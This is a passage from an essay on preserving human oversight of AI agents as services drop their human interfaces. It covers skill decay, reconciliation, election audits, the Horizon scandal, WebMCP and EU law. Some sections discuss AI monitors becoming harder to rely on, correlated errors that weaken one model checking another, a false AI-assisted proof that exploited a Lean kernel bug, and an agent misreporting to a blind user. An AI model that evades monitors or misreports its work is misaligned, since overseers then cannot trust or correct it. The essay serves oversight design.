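AI law does not yet have a comparable rule. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, but Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how they should keep that competence once AI does the routine work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which they say depends partly on the overseer's ability to identify errors. That is a good reason to measure the ability, but it does not establish how much is enough.

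Gan and Gan suggest taking three elements from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without help, a regular test, and supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs, not on hours. For the clerks, this could mean checking 50 payments a month by hand at first, and more if they miss too much on the next test.

### A staggered trial

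Gan and Gan propose a trial to test whether giving people an automated checker makes them lose checking skill. Teams that do the same recurring task would all get the checker, at different times and in random order. A company with 12 accounts teams, for example, could give it to three more teams every six months. Just before the third group started, the researchers could compare teams that had used the checker for a year, for six months and not at all.

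They would test everyone's skill before the first team got the checker and again at intervals, each time with the checker switched off. They would also record how much each team relied on the checker and how much practice and training people got.

The random order is the main improvement over before-and-after comparisons such as the Polish colonoscopy study, because something like a busy winter would affect teams with and without the checker alike. The researchers could also give extra training to some teams at random. If those teams kept their skill while the others lost it, a company would know that training can replace the missing practice.

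The trial could also show that the worry is exaggerated. If skill stayed the same while practice fell, people in that job might not lose much by relying on a checker.

The trial would be hard to run well. The expected losses of skill are small compared with the uncertainty of a single test, so the researchers would need many cases or many teams. Every team eventually gets the checker, which leaves little time to observe losses that take years to develop. Regular tests without help also give people practice, so the trial might preserve some of the skill whose loss it is meant to measure.

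### Somewhere to practise

In the model, an organisation can always pay for its staff to practise. But if a payment service has closed its interface for people, a clerk can't prepare payments there by hand, however much the company is willing to spend.

In the simulated organisation with the weak checker, about two-thirds of the new skill formed each period comes from practice and the rest from training. If practice became impossible and training stayed the same, skill would eventually settle at about 1.8 instead of 5.12. Detection when the checker first failed would then be about 41% instead of 75%. The organisation would probably buy more training, but in the model each additional unit costs more than the last. Retraining during a failure would also be harder if it depended on working in the service.

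A clerk can practise some skills without the service, such as finding the right total using old invoices and a spreadsheet. But practising how to find a past payment, see who changed a supplier's bank details or reverse a mistake requires the service itself or a good imitation of it.

Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training, which found that simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. It is less clear that planned exercises can cover the full range of cases people meet in ordinary work. A clerk who redoes real payments sees smudged scans and forgotten credit notes that an exercise designer may not think to include.

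A simulator also has to keep matching the real system. The new reactor rules require a plant to show that its simulator is good enough for people to learn and demonstrate the skills they need. The simulator must match the reactor's most recent fuel load. The plant must test it throughout its life and either correct discrepancies promptly or justify leaving them. For a payment service, the equivalent would be a test copy that gets every update when the live service does and contains realistic invoices and records.

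No regulator requires this for clerks, as one does for reactor operators. A payment company that has stopped maintaining its customer screen has little commercial reason to maintain a practice version. The test copy could easily fall out of date, as the old text-only web pages did, and clerks would then be practising on a service that no longer exists.

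## Checking results when no person can operate the service

A clerk may be able to check a payment without practising on the payment service or even opening it. People often check results they could not have produced. A passenger who can't fly a plane knows whether it landed in the right city, and a company that can't make toner cartridges can count the 20 it ordered. If most of an agent's work can be checked this way, closing services to human operators may harm oversight much less than the loss of screens and skills suggests.

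Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. The puzzle 3-SAT has a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three has to be in its given position. With 200 switches there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible settings, far too many to try. But if an agent produces a setting that is supposed to satisfy 1,000 rules, a person who spends ten seconds on each rule can check it in under three hours.

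The person can check a setting using only the rules, without access to the agent or its software. But if the agent reports that no setting works, the person has nothing so short to check. The blind user had the same difficulty when the agent wrongly reported that Microsoft Word had no custom margins.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A fairly small program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who found the proof or whether anybody understands it.

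In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned how the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows with the number of switches, *n*. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis there was a constant *c* above zero such that every method needed at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the new algorithm's exponent as a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c* above zero.

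Russell Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. He had proposed the hypothesis it refutes with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999. He and his colleagues produced a clearer version before publication and plan another that people can read in full. Because the proof was also written in Lean, others could rely on the result before they had followed the argument. Fortnow had not verified the proof, but two days after the announcement he considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

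People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lean's reference manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the user intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that someone can easily write a complicated statement, name it after the Riemann hypothesis, and prove something else.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement of the theorem without judging the proof. The statement was correct, and although its bound is somewhat weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper, it still refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Szeider also calculated that the paper's algorithm tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm wouldn't give a company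 faster scheduling software even if the theorem is correct.

Reading a formal statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release with 249 pages of mathematics and only twelve main formal statements. But somebody still has to read those statements, and OpenAI's files listed the release as "agent-reviewed". Press announcements can't replace this reading, because they can suggest more than was proved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's result about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids was narrower than the announcement had suggested.

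The checker can also be faulty. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel (skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). A separate checker called nanoda had a different bug, and a single false proof could exploit both (Lean, 2026). The developers fixed the kernel within days, three months before the refutation appeared. Lean's manual treats AI proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious and recommends a stricter checking procedure for them.

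### Why a payment has no theorem

Programmers have proved that a few pieces of software, such as the small operating system kernel seL4, behave as their specifications require. A payment company could prove that its software follows some rules, for example that it never pays more than the recorded invoice total, or that every amount taken from one account appears in another.

Such a proof would not have stopped the payment of 10,000. The agent misread the invoice and recorded the total as 10,000, so the payment did not exceed the recorded total. To rule out the mistake, the statement being proved would have to compare the payment with what the company really owed. That depends on the paper invoice, the contract, any credit notes and whether the toner arrived, and a proof can account for these only if somebody enters them correctly.

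Many tasks don't even have a rule to prove. An employee who asks for a convenient hotel near a client's office could list a maximum price and distance, but would probably still turn down some hotels that met both. Companies should write more precise specifications for agents where they can, but the person who writes one has to know the work well enough to notice what the specification is missing.

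### Reconciling the mistaken payment

The clerk can instead use records that other people keep. The bank records what left the account, the supplier records what arrived, and somebody can open the box that the courier leaves. Comparing two records of the same thing and explaining every difference is called reconciliation, and the clerk can do it without opening the payment service.

Suppose the invoice for 1,000 was for 20 toner cartridges at 50 each, and the agent keeps the company's ledger as well as paying its bills. After the mistake, the records look like this:

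| Record | Who made it | Amount owed | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company ledger | The agent | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bank statement | The bank | Not shown | 10,000 |
| Supplier's statement | The supplier | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Order and delivery | The buyer and the warehouse | 20 × 50 = 1,000 | Not shown |

The clerk first compares the ledger with the bank statement, as most companies do each month. Both show 10,000, so the payment passes. The bank's record is independent of the agent, but it shows only what the agent paid, not what the company owed.

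The error is visible in the supplier's statement, which shows 10,000 received for an invoice of 1,000, leaving the company with a credit of 9,000. Bookkeepers know that a difference divisible by nine often comes from swapped digits or an extra zero, so the clerk knows roughly what to look for. The order and the delivery confirm that the company owed 1,000.

This supports the objection, since the clerk found a serious mistake even though the service had no human path and the clerk didn't know how to make a payment. But the clerk had to know that a match with the bank statement was not enough. The reconciliation also came after the money had gone, so the company now depends on the supplier to return it.

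If a thief changes the supplier's bank details, the bank statement shows 1,000 paid while the supplier's statement shows 1,000 still owed. Before the first payment to the new account, the clerk can prevent this by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had, because the number on a forged invoice may belong to the thief.

The agent must not be able to change any of these records before they reach the clerk. If the agent manages the company's mailbox and files the supplier's statements, those statements are no longer independent of the agent. A digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the file, would let the agent deliver a bank statement safely. The agent could still leave out a statement, but the clerk can detect this by checking that each one opens with the previous one's closing balance.

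Physical goods are the easiest to check, because the clerk can count 20 cartridges. If the agent buys advertising, the company may have only the seller's own count of how many people saw it. Records like this are poor evidence of what a supplier delivered, though they are good evidence of what it received.

### Software independence and paper ballots

Election specialists call the protection that these records provide "software independence". *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006; revised by Rivest, 2008) defines a voting system as software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the election's outcome. The software can be wrong, as long as somebody can find out when it has changed the result.

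A touchscreen machine that keeps votes only in its memory fails this test, but a scanner that counts paper ballots can pass because officials can count the paper by hand. Rivest and Wack also describe a stronger form, in which officials can correct the outcome without holding the election again, as preserved paper ballots usually allow. The supplier's statement makes a wrong payment detectable but does not get the money back.

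Paper ballots are useful only if somebody examines them. A risk-limiting audit examines a random sample and continues to a full hand count unless the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand.

Suppose machines count 100,000 ballots and report 55,000 votes for one candidate and 45,000 for the other. If the reported winner did not actually win, the machines must have overstated the margin by at least 10,000 votes. A misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, which happens when a vote for one candidate is counted for the other. So the machines must have misread at least 5,000 ballots, or 5% of the total.

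Officials draw ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it. As with redone payments, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error if 5% of the records are wrong, so 59 matching ballots are enough for a risk limit of 5%. Officials would still need 59 for a million ballots with the same percentage margin, but they would need 598 if the margin were one percentage point.

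Real audits need somewhat larger samples because they allow for a few harmless discrepancies. Some voting machines keep no record that officials can match to an individual ballot, so officials can only tally the sampled paper ballots. This takes about 600 ballots on average for a ten-point margin.

Most US voters now use ballots that leave a paper record, but only some states require risk-limiting audits. Colorado began regular statewide audits in 2017, and Georgia, Rhode Island and Virginia also require them by law. Many other states recount the ballots from a fixed share of precincts or machines, however close the race was. Georgia's presidential margin in 2020 was about 12,000 votes in five million, so close that the state counted every ballot by hand. The hand count confirmed the winner and found several thousand ballots that counties had left out of their first totals.

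A paper record printed by a machine may be less independent than it looks. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard et al., 2020) describes a mock election in which machines changed a vote on each of 241 people's printed ballots. Without any prompting, 40% of voters looked over their printouts and only 6.6% reported a problem to a poll worker. If voters don't notice the change, a later hand count will count the wrong votes. A supplier's confirmation of an order is worthless as a record for the same reason if the supplier didn't read the order.

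The small sample also isn't enough for payments. In an election audit, errors too few to change the outcome don't matter, but every wrong payment matters to somebody. Financial auditors partly deal with this by sampling units of money instead of payments. A payment of 10,000 is then ten times as likely to be sampled as one of 1,000, which helps catch overpayments in particular.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

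In Britain, thousands of sub-postmasters, who run local Post Office branches as their own businesses, had to answer for a computer's accounts without any independent way to check them. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in the branches. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference, and it prosecuted many of those it accused.

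Sub-postmasters operated Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, through a screen every day. They could count the cash in their branches, but they could not independently work out how much should have been there. In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found in 2019 that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. It also found that the reports available to sub-postmasters were too limited for them to investigate properly.

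One Horizon bug was named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, where, in 2015, a sub-postmaster recorded the delivery of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not respond properly, and repeated key presses recorded the delivery four times. Horizon's records then showed £32,000 delivered, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. The error was recognisable because the same delivery appeared four times. A sub-postmaster who saw only an unexplained total would have had little evidence of what had gone wrong.

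Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times as his shortfalls grew to about £25,000. The Post Office sued him. The court treated the Horizon accounts he had signed as his own and required him to prove them wrong. He lost in 2007 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in legal costs.

Better records existed for some transactions. Banks and government departments kept their own accounts of business done at branches, and Fujitsu kept detailed logs. But the Post Office controlled the sub-postmasters' access to most of this evidence. Even a record that is independent of the software can be useless to the person under suspicion if the other side in the dispute decides who may see it.

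A public inquiry has since heard 298 witnesses over 226 days of hearings, according to Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to victims and their compensation. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the inquiry concluded Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. About 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, according to the article, and the inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result.

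The rest of the final report has taken longer. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date and described even that as unlikely. Until the later volumes appear, the 2019 judgment remains the best source on what sub-postmasters could and couldn't investigate.

A clerk who has to sign an AI agent's ledger each month, and can't get the supplier's statements, would be in much the same position as Castleton. However, Horizon was not an AI agent, and the Post Office's conduct did as much damage as the software.

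### When a second agent checks the first

If people can't operate a service and nobody else keeps a record, the company can send a second agent to check the first. The second agent can open the service and compare a payment with its invoice. This costs little, and the agent can check every payment instead of a sample. Its agreement is weaker evidence if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

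Suppose each agent, working alone, gets 1% of 6,000 monthly payments wrong, which is 60 payments. An error gets through if both agents misread the same invoice and reach the same wrong amount. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second agent would misread only 1% of the 60 invoices the first misread, or fewer than one a month.

However, different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

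The table uses the 60% figure for illustration, although that figure comes from test questions rather than invoices. The table shows different rates at which the second agent makes mistakes on payments that the first agent got wrong.

| Second agent also wrong on | Wrong payments both agree on | Disagreements to resolve | Agreed payments that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the first agent's errors | 0.4 | 119 | 1 in 16,000 |
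| 25% | 9 | 96 | 1 in 660 |
| 50% | 18 | 72 | 1 in 330 |
| 90% | 32 | 34 | 1 in 180 |

*Expected results for 6,000 payments a month, rounded.*

Without a second agent, 1 payment in 100 would be wrong, so a checker helps even when its errors are strongly correlated with the first agent's. But as the errors overlap more, the improvement shrinks from a factor of more than 100 to less than two. The agents also disagree less, so a manager who watched only the agreement rate would see it rise from 98.0% to 99.4% and might conclude that the check was working better.

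Buying a better model may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. The models in both studies are old, so the percentages may have changed.

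A company can measure how often both agents make the same errors on its own work. It collects invoices whose errors were found some other way, such as through suppliers' statements, and gives them to the second agent without the first agent's answers. If the second agent repeats 12 of 40 known errors, roughly 30% of similar errors will get through. The true figure could be higher, because undiscovered errors may be the ones that both agents make.

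Makers of proof checkers have a similar problem. Lean4lean, a second checker for Lean proofs, derives directly from the original kernel, and Lean's site for comparing checkers warns that Lean4lean probably shares some of the kernel's bugs. Nanoda was a better second check in the case of the July bug because it did not have that bug.

Giving the agents different evidence probably helps more than giving them different role names while they do the same work. One agent could read the invoice while the other calculates the amount from the order and the delivery note. Two agents that read the same smudged scan may both see an extra zero, and using different models will not help if the service sends both agents a false balance.

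### What the UK AI Security Institute found about monitors

Companies also use a second model as a monitor, which watches an agent and can block an action before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, published its results on monitoring in December 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes monitors as a core way to stop harmful actions, but warns that several of the properties that make monitors work are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

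The institute had anticipated the problem in May in *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how effective they are.

These monitors usually read an agent's actions, its reasoning text or both. They can stop an agent that tries to do something it clearly shouldn't, such as sending the company's money to an account it chose itself. A monitor that reads only the agent's trace has no advantage over a person in finding the misread invoice. The institute's findings are a reason to keep using bank and supplier records even when monitors seem to work well, since those records don't depend on how openly a model reasons.

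### Which errors each check can catch

The checks below need no human path in the service where the agent acted. Each still relies on something outside the agent's control.

| Error | Check that can catch it | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a payment it never made | Bank statement | The bank's record reaches the clerk unaltered |
| The agent pays the wrong amount after misreading an invoice | Supplier's statement; order matched with delivery; perhaps a second agent | An honest supplier or an accurate order; a second agent with different weaknesses |
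| The agent pays the same invoice twice | Bank and supplier's statements | Somebody compares single payments, not only totals |
| The agent pays a thief's account | A call to the supplier before payment; the supplier's statement afterwards | A phone number from before the change |
| The goods never arrive | A count at the warehouse | Something physical to count |
| The service later changes its own record | A copy kept elsewhere | Somebody saved the copy in time |
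| The software breaks an exact rule | A proof or a separate calculation | A correct rule and correct inputs |
| A proof contains a false step | A proof checker such as Lean | A sound checker |
| A proof establishes the wrong statement | A person who reads the statement | Knowledge of the subject |
| The agent overlooks a better option | Perhaps a second agent that searches separately | The service shows the option to the second agent |

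Overlooked options are the hardest to catch. If another shop sold the same toner for 800 instead of 1,000, the order, the parcel, the bank statement and the supplier's statement would still match. The clerk could find the cheaper offer only by searching for it, and if the shops sell only through agents, the clerk has to ask an agent to search.

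## Deciding whether a service may drop its human path

A shop can end up selling only through agents even though nobody there wanted to stop customers from checking its offers. Services often drop their human path through a series of sensible decisions about cost, so an overseer who wants to keep that path open has to argue about money as well as safety.

### Why companies close paths without meaning to weaken oversight

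Suppose the payment company spends 600,000 a year on its web interface for people, which covers developers, testing, security and support. With a million human sessions a year, each session costs 0.60. Then most customers switch to agents, and human sessions fall to 20,000. Each session now costs 30, although the company's total spending and the quality of the interface haven't changed. A manager who compares 30 with the tiny cost of an agent's API call has an obvious reason to propose dropping the interface.

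Other teams have their own reasons to drop the human path. Developers release a new function as a tool for agents and put off building the screen, and the security team would like one fewer login to defend. Keeping two interfaces consistent also takes work every time either one changes. *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way for web pages to declare tools to agents, notes that keeping features aligned across different ways of using a system makes development significantly more complex.

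The company may save less than it expects. If 200,000 of the 600,000 pays for logins, servers and security that the agents also need, closing the human interface saves only 400,000.

### What session counts leave out

A session count gives the same weight to a customer who glances at a balance and a clerk who finds a payment of 10,000 on an invoice for 1,000, an overpayment of 9,000. If every error caught through the interface would otherwise have cost 9,000, the interface pays for itself once people catch 67 errors a year, or about one in every 300 sessions. If customers would have recovered two-thirds of the money anyway, it takes 200 errors, or one in every 100 sessions. The session log doesn't record what people found, so it can't show whether the interface reaches either number.

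Customers also get most of this benefit, while the payment company pays for the interface. A company could therefore save money by closing a human path that is worth more than it costs.

The human path's value in emergencies is even harder to see in the figures. Suppose the agent route fails once in 20 years, the failure would cost customers 20 million, and a working human path would prevent the whole loss. The path is then worth an average of a million a year for emergencies alone, but in 19 years out of 20 the log would show no emergency use. The path can prevent the loss only if it doesn't depend on whatever failed and can handle the sudden demand.

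Poor upkeep can also cause low use. When sessions fall, the company cuts the maintenance budget. Pages get slower and new details go missing, so some clerks give up and ask the agent, and sessions fall again. At the next budget review, the company takes the drop as proof that people no longer want the interface. To break this loop, it needs to know how many people tried to check something and failed, which it can find out by running a usability test with planted errors.

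### Four questions to ask before a closure

The overseer should first assess the harm that unnoticed errors could cause. The assessment should cover the worst plausible case as well as the average, because a single fault in an agent can affect thousands of accounts in the same way. It should also consider who would be harmed, since a customer who loses a week's income may have no savings to cover it. If the worst plausible case is a nuisance, the company can close the human path without further assessment.

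If the harm could be serious, the overseer looks for other checks. A bank or supplier statement may be enough, but the person who needs it must be able to get it. Somebody should also try the check with the human path switched off, because a check that relies on a clerk looking something up on the old page will stop working when that page is removed.

The overseer should next ask whether the company can reverse an agent's mistakes, which depends mostly on timing. If the company can recall a payment within one day but usually learns of errors from a monthly statement, it will usually find them too late to reverse them. The overseer should also ask whether a person can reverse a mistake directly or has to ask the agent that made it.

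The last thing to estimate is how long reopening the human path would take. Reopening requires software, records and trained people, and some of this work can't start until other work is finished. Suppose rebuilding the payment screens takes six months, converting the records takes two, and training the clerks takes four. The records can be converted during the rebuild, but the clerks need the finished screens to train on, so reopening takes ten months. Missing records can make reopening impossible, for example if the service never saved who approved a change of bank details and that information can't be recovered.

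Harm continues until somebody notices that the remaining checks have failed, and then until the path is open again. If errors cost *h* a month, noticing takes *D* months and reopening takes *R* months, the total is roughly

*h* × (*D* + *R*).

If the company loses 50,000 a month and takes one month to notice and ten to reopen the human path, it loses 550,000 in total. If it had kept the old screens working and skilled clerks in reserve, it might reopen the path in one month and lose 100,000. The formula assumes that nobody repairs the agent sooner and that reopening the path stops the losses, so it gives a cautious figure for planning.

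Companies tend to underestimate how hard it is to reopen a human path, because they know the old software still exists somewhere. The database it reads and the login system will both have changed. A company that relies on being able to reopen a path should reopen it for a day each year and time how long the reopening takes.

### Meeting rooms and disability benefits

These questions give very different answers for an office's meeting-room service and a government service that uses an agent to decide disability benefits.

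| | Meeting rooms | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if an error passes | Two groups arrive at the same room | Someone loses the money for food or rent |
| Other checks | People can see that the room is occupied | A bank statement shows the missing payment but not the reason |
| Reversal | One group moves | Back payment does not undo an eviction |
| Time to reopen | A day, with a paper list on each door | About 15 months: nine for software, then six to train caseworkers |
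| Decision | Closure is reasonable | Keep the human path |

The office should still give staff someone to phone, because sending a wheelchair user to a room without step-free access is a more serious mistake than a double booking. But it doesn't need to maintain a booking screen to handle such mistakes.

Suppose the benefits service pays 200,000 people, and a fault makes the agent wrongly stop payments to 200 of them (0.1%) each month. If the agency takes two months to notice and another 15 to reopen the human path, the fault affects 3,400 people. If caseworkers can take over as soon as somebody notices, it affects about 400. The agency might repair the agent within weeks, but it would still need people who could read the case files to find out whose payments the agent had stopped by mistake.

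The payment service falls somewhere in between. Bank and supplier statements catch many errors without it, but they arrive late and don't show who changed a supplier's bank details. The company could probably drop some of its forms for routine payments, provided clerks can still see what happened and stop a payment quickly.

### Cheaper options than a full interface

A company can keep only part of its human interface. The costs below are invented to continue the example, and real costs will vary a lot. A separate interface for agents costs another 250,000.

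| Option | Cost per year | What the clerk can do | What the clerk can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human interface | 600,000 | Read, prepare, correct and reverse payments | Nothing important |
| Read-only view | 150,000 | See amounts, payees and past changes | Correct or stop anything |
| Complete export | 40,000 | Check past payments in a spreadsheet | See anything since the last export |
| Practice copy | 200,000 | Rehearse the work with test data | Check or change a real payment |
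| One interface for people and agents | 650,000 for both | The same as a full interface, if agents' actions appear on it | See actions that the developers left off the page |

A read-only view is cheap because it needs no payment forms and gives a thief less to exploit. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. A read-only view helps with knowledge but gives no power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. A clerk who signs off the account each month, but can only watch a payment of 10,000 leave it, is in this position. The company can largely fix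 this with a "freeze" button, or a phone line to staff who can stop a payment themselves.

The view also has to help people decide where to look. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers. They often tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. A clerk with a plain list of 6,000 payments would probably do no better, so the view should at least let the clerk sort by amount and find payments whose bank details have changed.

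An export costs the least and is the only option here that leaves the customer with records if the payment company shuts down. When HMRC closed its free filing website, users who hadn't saved their returns had to ask for copies. An overseer needs the export to include the history of changes as well as the final figures, in a format that an ordinary spreadsheet program can open.

A read-only view and an export together cost 190,000, and a practice copy brings the total to 390,000. That is about two-thirds of the cost of the full interface, and the clerk still couldn't correct a real payment. A company that needs all three may be better off keeping the full interface.

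### Whether WebMCP keeps a person on the page

A shared interface would avoid much of the upkeep problem, because developers would have to maintain the page for agents to use. The most prominent attempt is WebMCP, a proposed web standard led by engineers at Microsoft and Google. It takes ideas from MCP but works inside a web page, which offers some of its functions as tools that an agent in the browser calls instead of clicking buttons.

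*WebMCP* (Walderman, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the document that introduced the proposal, gives the example of Maya, who wants a dress for a wedding. Her agent calls one tool to get a list of dresses with descriptions, prices and photos. It picks the suitable ones and calls a second tool to show only those on the page, which Maya browses herself. She can't see how the agent made its selection, but she can clear the filter and look at every dress in the shop. If the shop had only an interface for agents, she would have only the agent's list.

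The proposal's stated aims favour the person overseeing the agent. According to minutes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2025), which develops web standards, its scope there is work in which "the user maintains visibility and remains in control". Walderman and colleagues say they are not trying to support browsing with no person present or fully autonomous agents, or to replace human interfaces.

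Little in the technology enforces these aims. *Incubation* (2026), a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), records an August 2026 call in which one of WebMCP's editors explained that the interface cannot verify whether a human is controlling the browser. He called this a product decision. Google's guidance has also become less strict about "headless" use, in which a browser runs without a visible window. In May, Chrome for Developers (2026) said that tools needed a visible tab or similar view and that headless calls were unsupported. By October, it said headless use "may be possible", while still describing WebMCP as primarily for local browsing with a human in the loop.

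The rules for asking a person's permission are also unfinished. The April 2026 draft of the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* included a function for this but left its steps as "TODO". Its sections on security, privacy and accessibility had headings but no text. It let developers label a tool as read-only but had no label for irreversible actions. In June, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the group agreed to first specify an "interactive" way of asking for input. It postponed the question of how to reach a person who follows along in a chat app while their agent runs on a remote server.

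The TAG had not reached a final position by late October, but it warned that WebMCP could produce a "web for agents" that people can no longer use through the normal input methods. Users might not know which tools a page has without asking the agent. Members disagreed about how much each concern mattered. Some wanted the group to finish the form-based version of WebMCP first, in which developers label an ordinary web form so that people and agents can both use it. But an accessibility reviewer quoted in minutes from W3C (2026) asked whether such forms would be visible to people or hidden from them.

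Developers prefer the other version, which lets them write tools in JavaScript without a form. By August, pages in Chrome's public trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form-based tools about 20,000 times. WebMCP's supporters reply that forms can't express much of what modern sites do, such as adding an overlay to a picture. They also say it is faster. In a benchmark that one company posted to the review, agents that worked through the page's structure used roughly five to ten times as many tokens as agents with WebMCP and took four to five times as long.

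Apple's Safari team opposes the proposal. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) reports the team's argument that an agent is in effect assistive technology and should operate a site as its user would. The team argues that if a page is hard for agents to use, developers should improve it for everyone. It also says that nothing guarantees a tool matches its description, in a passage quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*.

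Safari's approach would protect human paths better, because it gives companies no second route to favour. But a company that wants the speed can already build an API or an MCP server with no page at all, and WebMCP is better than that. An overseer dealing with a WebMCP site should ask that every tool that changes something also change the visible page, and that the change appear in a history a person can open. The April draft didn't require either. A parity test can then show whether the site does both.

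### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would not normally count as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the oversight requirement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the original date for stand-alone systems as 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

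Article 14 mainly covers design, requiring makers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, with "appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and to stop the system safely, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the AI system itself produces those logs.

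Neither article requires the services an agent uses to have a human path. The duties concern the AI system, so a company could comply by providing a good control panel for its agent, even if the payment service the agent uses had no screen. Arguably, though, the articles sometimes require a human path indirectly. If an agent rejects a job applicant and records this in a personnel system that only agents can operate, the overseer may be unable to reverse the decision without the agent's help. A regulator could reasonably find that this falls short of Article 14. No court can have settled the point yet, because the duties don't apply until 2027.

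Other laws guarantee a human or non-digital alternative in particular situations:

| Law or proposal | What it offers |
|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Human intervention in certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects |
| EU Directive 2023/2673, applying since June 2026 | A person to talk to when a company sells financial services through online tools such as chatbots |
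| Brussels region's ordinance on digital public services, 2024 | Generally, a counter, a phone line and post alongside online procedures |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US Senate bill from 2025 | A right to ask for a transfer to a human in the United States |
| White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Human alternatives and a fallback when an automated system fails; never binding |

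These laws protect the person who deals with an organisation more than the person who checks an agent. A benefit claimant in Brussels may be able to reach an official at a counter, but the official can only report what the agency's system displays. If only agents can use that system, the official is passing on an agent's answer. None of these laws gives a clerk at a private company the right to open a supplier's payment page. For now, the clerk's employer has to negotiate that right into its contract with the supplier before signing.

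### The argument that many small closures add up

Each closure affects one service, but the same cost argument applies to thousands of others. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over society as AI replaces them in many separate cases like these, even if no AI seizes power.

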